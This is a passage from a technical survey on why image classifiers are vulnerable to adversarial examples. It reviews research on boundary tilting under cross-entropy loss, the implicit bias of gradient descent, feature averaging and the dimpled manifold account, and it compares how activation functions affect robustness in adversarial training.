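Distorted gradients can't explain the improvement over ordinary training in this test. But a random search can miss adversarial examples, so these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points, the WideResNet with the bounded logit function scored 13.9%, less than half its score under Square Attack. However, Kanai and colleagues chose the settings separately for each attack, so the two scores may belong to different networks. They also trained only one network per setting for these tests. In networks that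 had already been trained adversarially, limiting the logits changed the scores under Square Attack by at most about one percentage point.

In another version, training could adjust the scale of the bounded function's output. The scale grew, the logits became large again, and the gain in robustness disappeared. Changing the scale at the last step does not move the boundary, so the rest of the network must have learned a different function. The norms of the convolutional layers, which measure how much a layer can enlarge the biggest change in any single value, are consistent with this. They averaged 19.6 after ordinary training, 11.2 with the fixed bounded function and 20.1 with the adjustable one. Kanai and colleagues leave open why small logits help.

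### Whether cross-entropy tilts the boundary

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) argue in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that training a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss and gradient descent can place its decision boundary much closer to the training points than necessary.

The boundary tilting described earlier comes from the way gradient descent updates the weights w and the bias b. Each step adds a multiple of every training point to w, positive for one class and negative for the other, and adds the same multiples to b. Suppose all the points in both classes have the same value Δ along some direction. Each step then changes the weight in that direction by Δ times the change in b. If both start at zero, the weight always equals Δ · b, even though it does nothing to separate the classes.

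For example, let class A be the single point (21, 1) and class B the point (19, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line through 20, which is 1 away from both points. A 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues implies that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches a different boundary. Its parameters approach the direction of the classifier that minimizes w₁² + w₂² + b² while giving class A a logit of at least 1 and class B a logit of at most −1.

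| Classifier | Logits at A and B | w₁² + w₂² + b² | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 20 | 1 and −1 | 401 | 1 |
| x₁ − 10x₂ − 10 | 1 and −1 | 201 | 0.0995 |

Splitting the offset of 20 between the bias and the useless second weight reduces the sum of squares and brings the boundary ten times closer. The classifiers have the same logits and the same loss on the two points.

The general theorem covers separable points that lie in an affine subspace, such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. All the points then share a fixed value Δ_k along each of several perpendicular directions. If γ is the largest possible margin, training with cross-entropy gives a margin of at most

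1 / √(1/γ² + B² · (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …))

Here B is the bias after scaling the classifier so that the closest values of w · x in the two classes differ by 2. In the example, γ = 1, B = −10 and Δ = 1, which gives 1/√101, or about 0.0995.

Nar and colleagues conclude that a poor margin becomes more likely as the dimension of the subspace falls, because the sum then contains more terms. But that sum is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace, and B also depends on this distance. If the second coordinate of both points is 10 instead of 1, B shrinks to about −0.2 and the boundary distance rises to 0.45. At 100, the boundary distance is 0.98. The data's position relative to the origin therefore matters more than their low dimension.

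Subtracting the average of the two points from each would solve the problem in this example, since the boundary could then pass through the origin without any bias. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) explains why this doesn't work in general. Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the points closest to the boundary. A point with a logit of 2 has about 2,600 times as much influence on the next step as one with a logit of 10. The bound therefore depends on where the closest points are, and they can be far from the origin even when the whole dataset averages to zero. Nobody can centre those points in advance, because training determines which ones they are.

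### From linear classifiers to images

To apply the theorem to deep networks, Nar and colleagues treat the last layer as a linear classifier of the features that the earlier layers compute. They trained a four-layer convolutional network, with 84 features before the last layer, to distinguish planes from horses in CIFAR-10. After training by gradient descent with momentum, the features of the training images lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With the Adam optimizer or with batch normalization, almost all the variation in the features lay in about 20 dimensions.

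Features can be low-dimensional without satisfying the theorem's condition for a poor margin. If the subspace passes through the origin and the classes vary in all its directions, every Δ_k is zero and the bound allows the best possible margin. This happens in the case Nar and colleagues prove, where a linear layer that starts with zero weights ends up placing all the features on one line through the origin. Two-dimensional features like those in the experiment could satisfy the condition, for instance if they lie along a line that misses the origin.

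An attacker can change the features only by changing pixels, so a tilted boundary does no harm if no small change to the image moves the features in the direction of the tilt. But a wide margin in feature space can correspond to a tiny distance between images if the earlier layers are steep.

The remedy that Nar and colleagues propose, differential training, replaces single images with pairs, one from each class. For a linear classifier, the loss for a pair x and y is

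ln(1 + exp(−w · (x − y)))

Subtracting one point from the other cancels any value they share, so training puts no weight on the directions that caused the tilt. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate then provably approaches the direction of the boundary with the largest margin. The user chooses the bias afterwards.

For neural networks, this loss failed to produce a large margin between images in their experiments. They got one by switching to squared error on the pairs, which trains the outputs for x and y to differ by exactly 1:

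(w · φ(x) − w · φ(y) − 1)²

Here φ(x) stands for the features of x. The first version's failure suggests that using pairs was not enough, and that the second version's fixed target mattered.

Networks trained to tell planes from horses with cross-entropy and with the squared pair loss both reached zero training error, with test accuracies of 93.65% and 94.65% respectively. Projected gradient descent easily fooled the cross-entropy network, but it failed on most images against the squared pair loss network unless it made large changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also uses gradients, gave a similar result. Accuracy under attack was also nearly the same on training and test images, unlike in the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues, though that network had the harder task of telling all ten classes apart.

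Because both attacks follow gradients, the experiment doesn't rule out the distortion that Mosbach and colleagues found with logit squeezing. It also used only two classes and a small network. Nar and colleagues expect well-known losses other than cross-entropy to fail too, because low-dimensional features leave some weights with no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent can move these weights in ways that bring the decision boundary closer to the data.

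### Cross-entropy and squared error compared

In a more tightly controlled comparison, Nar and Sastry trained the same two-layer network on the same clusters of points in the plane, with the same optimizer, and changed only the loss. In all six pairs of runs, each pair with a different random start, the boundary lay much closer to the points with cross-entropy than with squared error. This is direct evidence that the loss can affect the boundary's distance from the points as well as the sharpness of the transition, but the experiment was only in two dimensions.

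One explanation for squared error is that the step size limits how steep the trained network can be. Gradient descent with a fixed step can settle only where the loss surface isn't too sharply curved, because otherwise each step overshoots. For a two-layer ReLU network, this implies an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant after training, and the bound decreases as the step size increases. With cross-entropy, the curvature fades as the logits grow. It is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and this is about 0.000045 at a logit of 10. A confident network's output can therefore change steeply with its input while the network still lies on a nearly flat part of the loss surface.

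The bound for squared error holds only if the training points that activate each hidden unit vary in every direction of input space. Photographs vary little in most directions, which makes the bound extremely loose. Nar and Sastry expect networks with several layers to violate this condition, because training tends to make middle-layer features low-dimensional.

The measurements by Khromov and Singh are also evidence that cross-entropy is not the only source of steepness. Slopes grew similarly with squared error, which does not reward ever larger logits. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the base learning rate was 0.005 for cross-entropy and 0.001 for squared error.

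Slope growth under squared error may be more informative about boundary distance than growth under cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the logit gap can grow along with the slope and leave the boundary where it was. Under squared error, the gap at a training image stays close to its target once the network has fitted that image. If the slope there grows later, the ratio of gap to slope falls, and so does the distance at which a nearly linear network would change its answer. However, Khromov and Singh's figures are for the steepest slope in the training set, and the slope at a typical image could have grown much less.

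## Which solution gradient descent picks

Yang and colleagues proved that several common image datasets have accurate classifiers whose boundary lies far from the data, but ordinary training does not find them. A network with more weights than training images can usually fit those images in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Researchers first studied it to explain why trained networks do well on new images. If this bias favours solutions whose boundary lies close to the data, it also helps explain adversarial examples.

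### Small weights and distant boundaries

Gradient descent on cross-entropy turns a linear classifier's parameters towards the smallest ones that give every training point a logit of at least 1 in favour of its own class. Without a bias, the parameters are the weights w, and the closest training points lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. The shortest w therefore puts the boundary as far as possible from those points.

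That is true only for Euclidean distance. If an attacker can change every input value by up to ε, the sum of the absolute weights matters instead. Suppose class A is a single point whose first value is 1 and whose other 100 values are 0.1. Class B is the same point with every sign reversed.

| Classifier | Euclidean distance to boundary | Change per value needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5 on the first value, 0.05 on each of the others | 1.41 | 0.18 |
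| Weight 1 on the first value, 0 on the others | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent approaches the first classifier. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, approaches the second. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied this mismatch in adversarial training in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They showed that changing the architecture by writing each weight of a linear classifier as a difference of two squares changes which solution gradient descent reaches, even though the classifier can still represent the same functions. No single bias is best for every dataset. When the inputs have few non-zero values and the correct rule uses all of them, keeping the Euclidean length of the weights small gives the better guarantee. In experiments with deep networks, the choice of algorithm affected robustness more as the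 attacks became larger.

With hidden layers, small weights can bring the boundary closer even in Euclidean distance. Lyu and Li and, separately, Ji and Telgarsky analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result covers ReLU networks in which multiplying all the weights and biases by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly, further training on cross-entropy turns its weights towards a solution of this problem:

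minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, N(x_i) is the logit, and y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the class. The solution only has to meet the first-order (KKT) conditions, which are the counterpart of a zero derivative in a problem with constraints, so it may not be the best one.

In a linear classifier, ‖θ‖ is the slope. In a network it is not, as an example from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, shows. There are d training points, each with the value √d in a different position and zeros everywhere else. Half belong to each class. Two networks fit them with one hidden unit per point:

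- In network A, the unit for point x_j has weights 2x_j/d and a bias of −1. It receives 1 at its own point and −1 at all the others.
- In network B, the unit has weights x_j/d and no bias. It receives 1 at its own point and exactly 0 at all the others.

In both networks, each unit adds its output to the logit or subtracts it, depending on the class of its point. Both networks give every training point a logit of exactly 1 or −1. The table shows the results for d = 3,072.

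| Network | Sum of squared weights and biases | Steepest slope next to a training point | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,148 | 0.036 | at least 27.7 |
| B | 3,073 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

Network B has the smaller weights, but it is about twenty times as steep and its boundary is about twenty times as close. The biases in network A keep the other units so far below zero that a small change can't switch them on, but in network B it can. An attacker can lower network B's logit from 1 to −1 by raising each of the 1,536 units of the opposite class by only 0.0013.

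### From the example to trained networks

The example doesn't show that training arrives at network B. Vardi and colleagues prove that it arrives at something similar when the training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. The KKT conditions force the weights of each hidden unit into the form

w_j = v_j · (λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + …)

The sum runs over the training points that switch the unit on, no λ is negative, and v_j is the unit's weight in the output layer. Because the training points are nearly perpendicular, moving an input in the direction −(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …) lowers the input to every unit with positive v_j and raises the input to every unit with negative v_j. With m training points and a fixed share in each class, a change of length about √(d/m) is enough to flip the classification of any positive point, and the opposite change flips any negative one. For the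 same points, there is a network that is robust to changes of length proportional to √d.

The direction depends only on the training data, so the same direction works for every point and for every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on those data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This matches the findings that adversarial examples often transfer between networks and that a single change can fool a network on many images.

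However, the theorem limits the number of training points, m. It allows up to d/3 points if they are exactly perpendicular, but only about eight random points when d = 3,072. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger sets, with up to d^1.5 random points and random labels (about 32,000 points when d = 1,000). At least 92% of the points ended up with nearly the smallest logit in the set, and changes much shorter than √d along a single direction flipped the classification of all these points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. They trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which requires logits of about 69 and far more training than image classifiers usually get.

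The 2022 theorem is also silent about new inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, close that gap with data that form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, each cluster belongs to one class, and Gaussian noise of up to 1 per input value spreads the points around the centres. The training set can be much larger than d. Three results hold with high probability when d is large enough:

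- A network with one unit per cluster, each with a negative bias, classifies new points correctly and tolerates any change up to √d/8.
- Every network that meets the KKT conditions also classifies new points correctly.
- If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of about √(d/k) nevertheless flips that trained network on almost every new point.

When the noise is small, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same data is just as accurate and tolerates changes of size proportional to √d. So neither the data nor the size of the network forces the boundary to be close to the examples. The direction of the change that fools the network depends only on the cluster centres, which would explain why the adversarial examples of 2013 transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

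But "large enough" is a demanding condition. At the highest noise level and with exactly perpendicular centres, two clusters satisfy the assumptions only if the network has at least about 1.4 million inputs, nine times as many as in an ImageNet image.

### Feature averaging

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights inside the fragile network for similar clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. The paper proves that gradient descent gives nearly the same weights to every hidden unit that pushes the output towards the positive class, and that these weights are proportional to the average of all the positive centres. The units that push the output towards the negative class likewise learn the average of the negative centres. This confirms, in this setting, a conjecture by Min and Vidal. Unlike the KKT results, it describes the network after a finite number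 of steps.

Suppose there are five clusters in each class and 3,072 inputs. The averaging network outputs a logit of 1 for an input at a positive centre. The attacker subtracts a tenth of each positive centre from this input and adds a tenth of each negative one. The positive units lose five tenths and the negative units gain five tenths, so the logit falls to zero. The change has a length of 17.5, compared with 55 for the input. In a network with a separate unit for each cluster, the same change slightly lowers the active unit's input and leaves the other units off, so the decision stays the same.

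Even so, averaging ten clusters brings the boundary only moderately closer, because no classifier could keep it farther away than 39, half the distance between two centres. A network that averages k features tolerates a change of about 1/√k of the input's length. To lower that to 1%, it would have to average 10,000 features, and 3,072 dimensions don't have room for that many perpendicular directions. Simple averaging can therefore explain only part of the fragility of image classifiers. Li and colleagues conjecture that deep networks also combine features in more complex ways.

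Li and colleagues also prove that finer labels can prevent averaging. If each training point is labelled with its cluster, and the network learns to predict the cluster, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single centre. Adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that tolerates changes proportional to √d. Finer labels alone don't guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts the cluster labels perfectly, with almost no loss, but still mixes the centres within each class and is as fragile as before. The implicit bias of gradient descent helps here because it leads training away from that solution.

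The proofs assume a fixed output layer, tiny initial weights and a number of inputs, d, that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that suggests around ten billion inputs. But the same two patterns appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 inputs. They also appeared when Li and colleagues trained two new layers on top of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, although the averaged features there were outputs of earlier layers rather than patterns of pixels.

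They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Some networks saw only the two merged labels, and others saw all ten. As the attacks grew, the networks trained with ten labels stayed more accurate on the two-class task. The same happened on MNIST with odd and even digits. This is the best evidence that the theory is relevant to deep networks, but ten labels could also help for reasons other than preventing averaging. Training with ten labels is certainly not enough to make a network robust, since the standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy had all ten too.

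### Directions that the data leave empty

In the boundary-tilting example, the classifier put a large weight on a direction in which all images have the value 0. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows how ordinary training leaves weight on such directions.

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training inputs to the weights of a hidden unit. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, so do all the updates. The part of the weights that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. Suppose the data leave ℓ of the d dimensions empty, and a share s of the hidden units are on at some input. With standard starting weights and a fixed output layer, the slope in the empty directions is then, with high probability, between

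√(sℓ/2d) and √(2sℓ/d)

About 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images lies in 216 of 3,072 dimensions. If we treat the other dimensions as empty and assume half the units are on, the slope along them is between 0.48 and 0.96. This is much smaller than the slopes of over 100 measured in trained CIFAR-10 networks, but the boundary can still be close if the logit is small. An input of length 55 with a logit of 5 and a slope of 0.7 would be about 7 from the boundary. Further training raises the logit without adding weight in the empty directions, so it should slowly move the boundary farther away along them.

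Melamed and colleagues also prove that a change in the empty directions flips the label. The same change works for every input, apart from its length and sign. Their proof requires many more empty dimensions than hidden units, and with 3,072 input dimensions it covers networks with at most eight hidden units.

They propose two remedies that follow from the mechanism. Smaller starting weights make the leftover weights smaller, and L2 regularization (a form of weight decay) shrinks them at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, shrinking them to 1/78 of their starting size would take about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. This would make the tolerated change comparable to the length of the input.

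Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST images to 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks with different starting scales in the first layer, and attacked 200 images. Smaller starting weights moved the decision boundary farther from the images in the directions where the data did not vary, and made unrestricted attacks harder. Attacks confined to the 32 dimensions succeeded at almost the same distance as with larger starting weights. Because the experiment changed only the starting weights, it is good evidence of a causal effect, but on data that had been deliberately flattened. Real photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so training can also change the weights in those directions. They also lie near a curved surface, a case that Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem.

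### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) had already proposed a similar but broader account in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They proposed that during training, the decision boundary first moves close to the whole surface on which natural images lie, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough to give images confident labels because the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the surface. An adversarial change crosses the boundary by moving the image a short way off the surface, in a direction unrelated to what the other class looks like, which would explain why such changes resemble noise.

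They observed both phases directly in small networks trained on points along a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further.

They also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder and split adversarial changes into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone was almost enough to flip the label, while the part along the surface hardly affected the logits. Attacks restricted to the surface needed much larger changes, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 these changes looked meaningful, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make a bird.

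The fact that the changes are perpendicular to the surface is weaker evidence than it seems. If the surface has 100 dimensions out of 3,072, even a random direction has only about 18% of its length along the surface. The distances on CIFAR-10 are ambiguous too. Shamir and colleagues note that the boundary was already quite close to the images before training, so the first phase can't be the only reason it is close afterwards.

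Experiments with noisy training images pose another difficulty for the dimple explanation. Shamir and colleagues suggest that training on such images should deepen the dimples, because most of the noise is perpendicular to the surface. But both Goodfellow and colleagues and Sutton and colleagues found that it gave little protection against attacks.

The account also doesn't explain transfer, which the paper calls the main open problem. A sheet in three dimensions has only two sides, so two networks can easily bend the boundary the same way. When there are thousands of perpendicular directions, the account gives no reason why both networks would bend it in the same one.

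The theorem of Melamed and colleagues supports the claim of a steep perpendicular slope for flat data. Shamir and colleagues suppose that training builds this slope because it is useful, but in the theorem the slope comes from weights that training did not change.

### Stable networks of a different size

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) make the broadest claim about training, concluding that deep learning with a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even when accurate, stable networks exist.

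Their theorem concerns a large family of specially constructed two-class problems. If the number of layers and units is fixed in advance and enough training and validation points are then drawn, with high probability some network of that size labels all the points correctly. But for any network of that size, there are arbitrarily small changes to at most two input values that make it wrong on several of the points. Another network with different dimensions labels all the points correctly and continues to do so when they change slightly.

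The instability affects every network of the chosen size, whatever method produced it, so the theorem shows that a fixed network is too small for enough data of this kind. Bastounis and colleagues point out that adversarial training can't help in these problems, because it searches among the same networks. The theorem therefore differs from the results on clusters, where gradient descent misses a robust solution within its reach.

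The amount of data the theorem requires depends on the widths of the hidden layers. It is proportional to the product of the widths, each increased by 1, raised to the power 1.5. The constant of proportionality is unspecified, but if it were 1, two hidden layers of 100 units would require about a million points, and three layers of 1,000 units would require about 30 trillion. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual situation in deep learning, where the network is large relative to its dataset and engineers choose bigger networks for bigger datasets.

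The theorem guarantees the network's stability only against changes of up to about 1/n⁴ per input value, again ignoring a constant factor, where n is at least the number of training points. For a million points, that is at most about 10⁻²⁴, far below the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A network could therefore be stable in the theorem's sense and still fail under every attack that researchers use on photographs.

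Bastounis and colleagues trace the instability in their proof to a feature that predicts the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They built their problems to contain such a feature, so whether the explanation applies to photographs depends on what features real images contain.

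## What activation functions contribute

The first artificial neurons used a hard threshold, which outputs 0 below a certain input and 1 above it. The output of a network of such units can jump even before it is converted into a class. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) outlines the activation functions that followed. Researchers adopted the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, as a differentiable substitute. Its slope is nearly zero for large inputs, which slows training, so ReLU replaced it. Smooth functions have since become standard again in large models, though not the sigmoid type.

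### A jump in slope is not a jump in value

ReLU is continuous and never enlarges the difference between two inputs, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *RCR-AF* (2025), which proposes a smooth replacement, confuses a jump in slope with a jump in value when it attributes "discontinuous decision boundaries" to ReLU. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. As an input passes a corner, a logit's slope might change from 2 to 5, but the logit itself doesn't jump.

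The table compares ReLU with four smooth functions. Curvature here means the size of the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Function | Formula | Maximum slope | Maximum curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 | infinite at 0, zero elsewhere |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + exp(x)) | 1 | 0.25 |
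| SiLU (or Swish) | x/(1 + exp(−x)) | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 1.13 | 0.80 |

The slope of SiLU at x is s + x · s · (1 − s), where s is the sigmoid of x. At x = 2.4, s is 0.917 and the slope reaches its maximum of 0.917 + 0.183 = 1.10.

ReLU is no steeper than softplus and slightly less steep than SiLU and GELU. In a chain of 50 activation layers with the same weights, switching from ReLU to SiLU would raise the product bound on the Lipschitz constant about 116-fold. The sigmoid's maximum slope is only a quarter of ReLU's, but training can offset this by making the weights four times larger.

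### The case against ReLU

One objection to ReLU is that its output has no upper limit. Once a unit is on, an attack can keep raising its output by raising its input, which fits the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence by Zantedeschi and others that capped ReLU's output. Combined with training on noisy images, the cap improved robustness to the one-step attack. A cap only helps if the attack pushes units up to it. Softplus, SiLU and GELU also grow without limit, so experiments that replace ReLU with one of them don't test this objection.

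The other objection is that ReLU's jumps in slope disturb training. If a unit has an input of 1 and a weight w, its output is max(0, w), and the gradient of that output with respect to w is 1 at w = 0.001 and 0 at w = −0.001. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) shows that, because of such switches, the training gradient of a ReLU network is not a Lipschitz function of its weights. The network's own Lipschitz constant, which measures sensitivity to the input rather than the weights, is still finite.

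*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) expresses the difference with an extra constant. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two settings of the weights, it assumes that the gradients of a ReLU network's outputs satisfy

‖gradient at θ₁ − gradient at θ₂‖ ≤ L · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + C

C is zero for a smooth network, but for a ReLU network it allows the gradient to change by a fixed amount even when the two settings are almost identical. The resulting theory predicts a "more craggy" loss surface in adversarial training.

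Each step of adversarial training uses the gradient with respect to the image to build an attack, then uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network. Poor gradients can therefore weaken both the attacks and the updates.

### Smooth adversarial training

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested this on a ResNet-50 and ImageNet. They trained with a one-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and tested with a 200-step attack of the same size. To separate the quality of the gradients from the shape of the network, they used a function called Parametric Softplus:

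(1/10) · ln(1 + exp(10x))

The smooth approximation never differs from ReLU by more than 0.07, but its slope changes gradually instead of jumping at zero. In the second, third and fourth rows of the table, the network still uses ReLU to compute its outputs and uses the approximation only for the gradients.

| Where Parametric Softplus replaces ReLU | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.0% |
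| Gradients for building attacks | 34.5% |
| Gradients for updating weights | 35.8% |
| Both kinds of gradient | 36.9% |
| Everywhere, including the finished network | 38.7% |

Of the 5.7 points gained, 3.9 came from training a network that still used ReLU. Doubling the number of attack steps gained only 0.6 points, and training the ReLU network for twice as long lowered its robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

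Every smooth function that Xie and colleagues tried in the full network gained at least 5.7 points. SiLU did best, with 42.3%, and also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images. Unlike ReLU, these functions also respond to negative inputs. To test whether that explained the gain, Xie and colleagues designed a function that stays at zero for all negative inputs and curves gently upwards from there. It reached 40.3%, which suggests that the response to negative inputs isn't the main reason for the gain.

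They also varied the ELU function, which equals x for positive inputs and a · (exp(x) − 1) for negative ones. ELU is smooth when a = 1 but not when a = 2, and raising a from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points. A version that stays smooth for every a lost at most 0.5 points. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because ELU's maximum slope also rises from 1 to 2, while the smooth version's stays at 1.

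As with logit squeezing, poor gradients can also make a network look harder to fool than it is. When Xie and colleagues gave a one-step attacker smoothed gradients, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 fell from 16.9% to 12.9%, and that of an adversarially trained one fell from 48.7% to 48.0%. Any such error would make ReLU look better than it is, so it can't explain why the smooth functions do better.

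### Replications on smaller images

The advantage was much less consistent on CIFAR-10. In Xie and colleagues' tests, softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. Their error on the training images was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports a different ranking for a larger network trained with a ten-step attack. SiLU came first and softplus fell below ReLU.

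| Function | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| SiLU | 51.4% | 59.5% |
| GELU | 50.7% | 59.4% |
| Softplus | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| ELU | 49.2% | 56.5% |

Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, did better than softplus even though it still has a corner at zero. The ReLU results had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point over ten runs, so several of these differences are too small to mean much. Gowal and colleagues conclude that the choice of function matters but that smoothness doesn't necessarily improve robustness.

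Some of the disagreement comes from the rest of the training recipe. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) tuned weight decay separately for ReLU and three smooth functions, then compared them across three datasets and many network sizes. With a basic recipe of 100 passes through the data, ReLU usually did at least as well as the smooth functions. With 400 passes and weights averaged over time, the smooth functions, especially SiLU, did meaningfully better than ReLU on CIFAR-10.

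*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that smaller networks benefit more from smooth functions. It also found that changing weight decay alone could shift robust accuracy by up to about 7 points, more than most of the differences between activation functions on CIFAR-10. Dang and colleagues more recently compared eleven functions and found that ReLU usually did best. However, they tested only against the one-step attack, a weak attack that ReLU's rough gradients can mislead.

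### Curvature instead of smoothness

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that what matters is how sharply the activation function bends. Near an image, let c be the distance of the logit from zero, g the local slope, and ν the largest curvature of the logit towards the boundary. If a quadratic curve describes the logit well, the boundary distance is at least

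(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = 1 and g = 1, this lower limit is 0.95 for ν = 0.1, 0.73 for ν = 1 and 0.36 for ν = 10. The logit bends towards zero, so a shorter step can reach zero. In a network with one hidden layer, the logit's curvature is a weighted sum of the activation function's second derivatives. Singla and colleagues present this as intuition rather than proof, since changing the activation function can also change the slope and the logit.

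In adversarial training experiments, activation functions with low curvature mainly reduced overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on training images was 82% with ReLU and 56% with SiLU, but on test images it was 49% with both. On CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy at the end of training was 24.3% with SiLU and 18.8% with ReLU. At each network's best point during training, however, the figures were 25.8% and 25.9%, so SiLU gave little benefit beyond what early stopping would have given. Leaky ReLU also reduced overfitting when its two slopes were similar enough, which shows that an activation function doesn't have to be smooth to do so.

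Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, instead look at how the loss curves as the weights change. Take a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and the loss ½(f − y)². For a weight that connects an input x to a unit with output weight v, the second derivative of the loss is

(v · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · v · σ″(z) · x²

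Here z is the unit's total input and σ is the activation function. The second term grows with the function's curvature and with the network's error, which stays large during much of adversarial training. Earlier research links sharply curved minima of the loss to worse results on new data, so Yu and colleagues expect too much curvature to do harm. They also expect too little to do harm, because the units become almost linear.

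Researchers tested three families of smooth activation functions, including x/(1 + exp(−αx)), which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. They raised α from 1 to 50 in each family and trained a network at each setting. The relationship between α and robust accuracy differed across the families, but the relationship between the function's maximum curvature and robust accuracy was nearly the same in all three, up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10 for two network sizes, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

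| Function (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Maximum curvature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1 | 43.1% |
| x/(1 + exp(−14x)) | 7 | 54.8% |
| ReLU | infinite | 51.4% |

ELU's low score shows that maximum curvature isn't the only property that matters. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, and they tuned the curvature of their own functions but not of the standard ones. They also measured the curvature of the loss in networks trained on ordinary images, so the measurements support their explanation only indirectly. On ImageNet, SiLU beat Parametric Softplus by 3.6 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, although Parametric Softplus's maximum curvature of 2.5 is much closer to the recommended range than SiLU's 0.5.

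### The function or the training

Adversarial examples don't require ReLU's corner. The sigmoid networks of 2013 were fragile without it, and the theorems on random networks also cover smooth activation functions. A fragile ReLU network can also stay fragile after it is made smooth. If we replace each ReLU with the smooth function (1/α) · ln(1 + exp(αx)), the output of each activation changes by at most (ln 2)/α for the same input. With a large enough α, the logits barely change, so the network still misclassifies an adversarial example that has a clear logit gap.

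The gains from smooth functions seem to come largely from better training. Xie and colleagues got about two thirds of the Parametric Softplus gain while the finished network still used ReLU. The results of Yu and colleagues point the same way, because SiLU and their best function can produce exactly the same networks:

x/(1 + exp(−14x)) = (1/14) · SiLU(14x)

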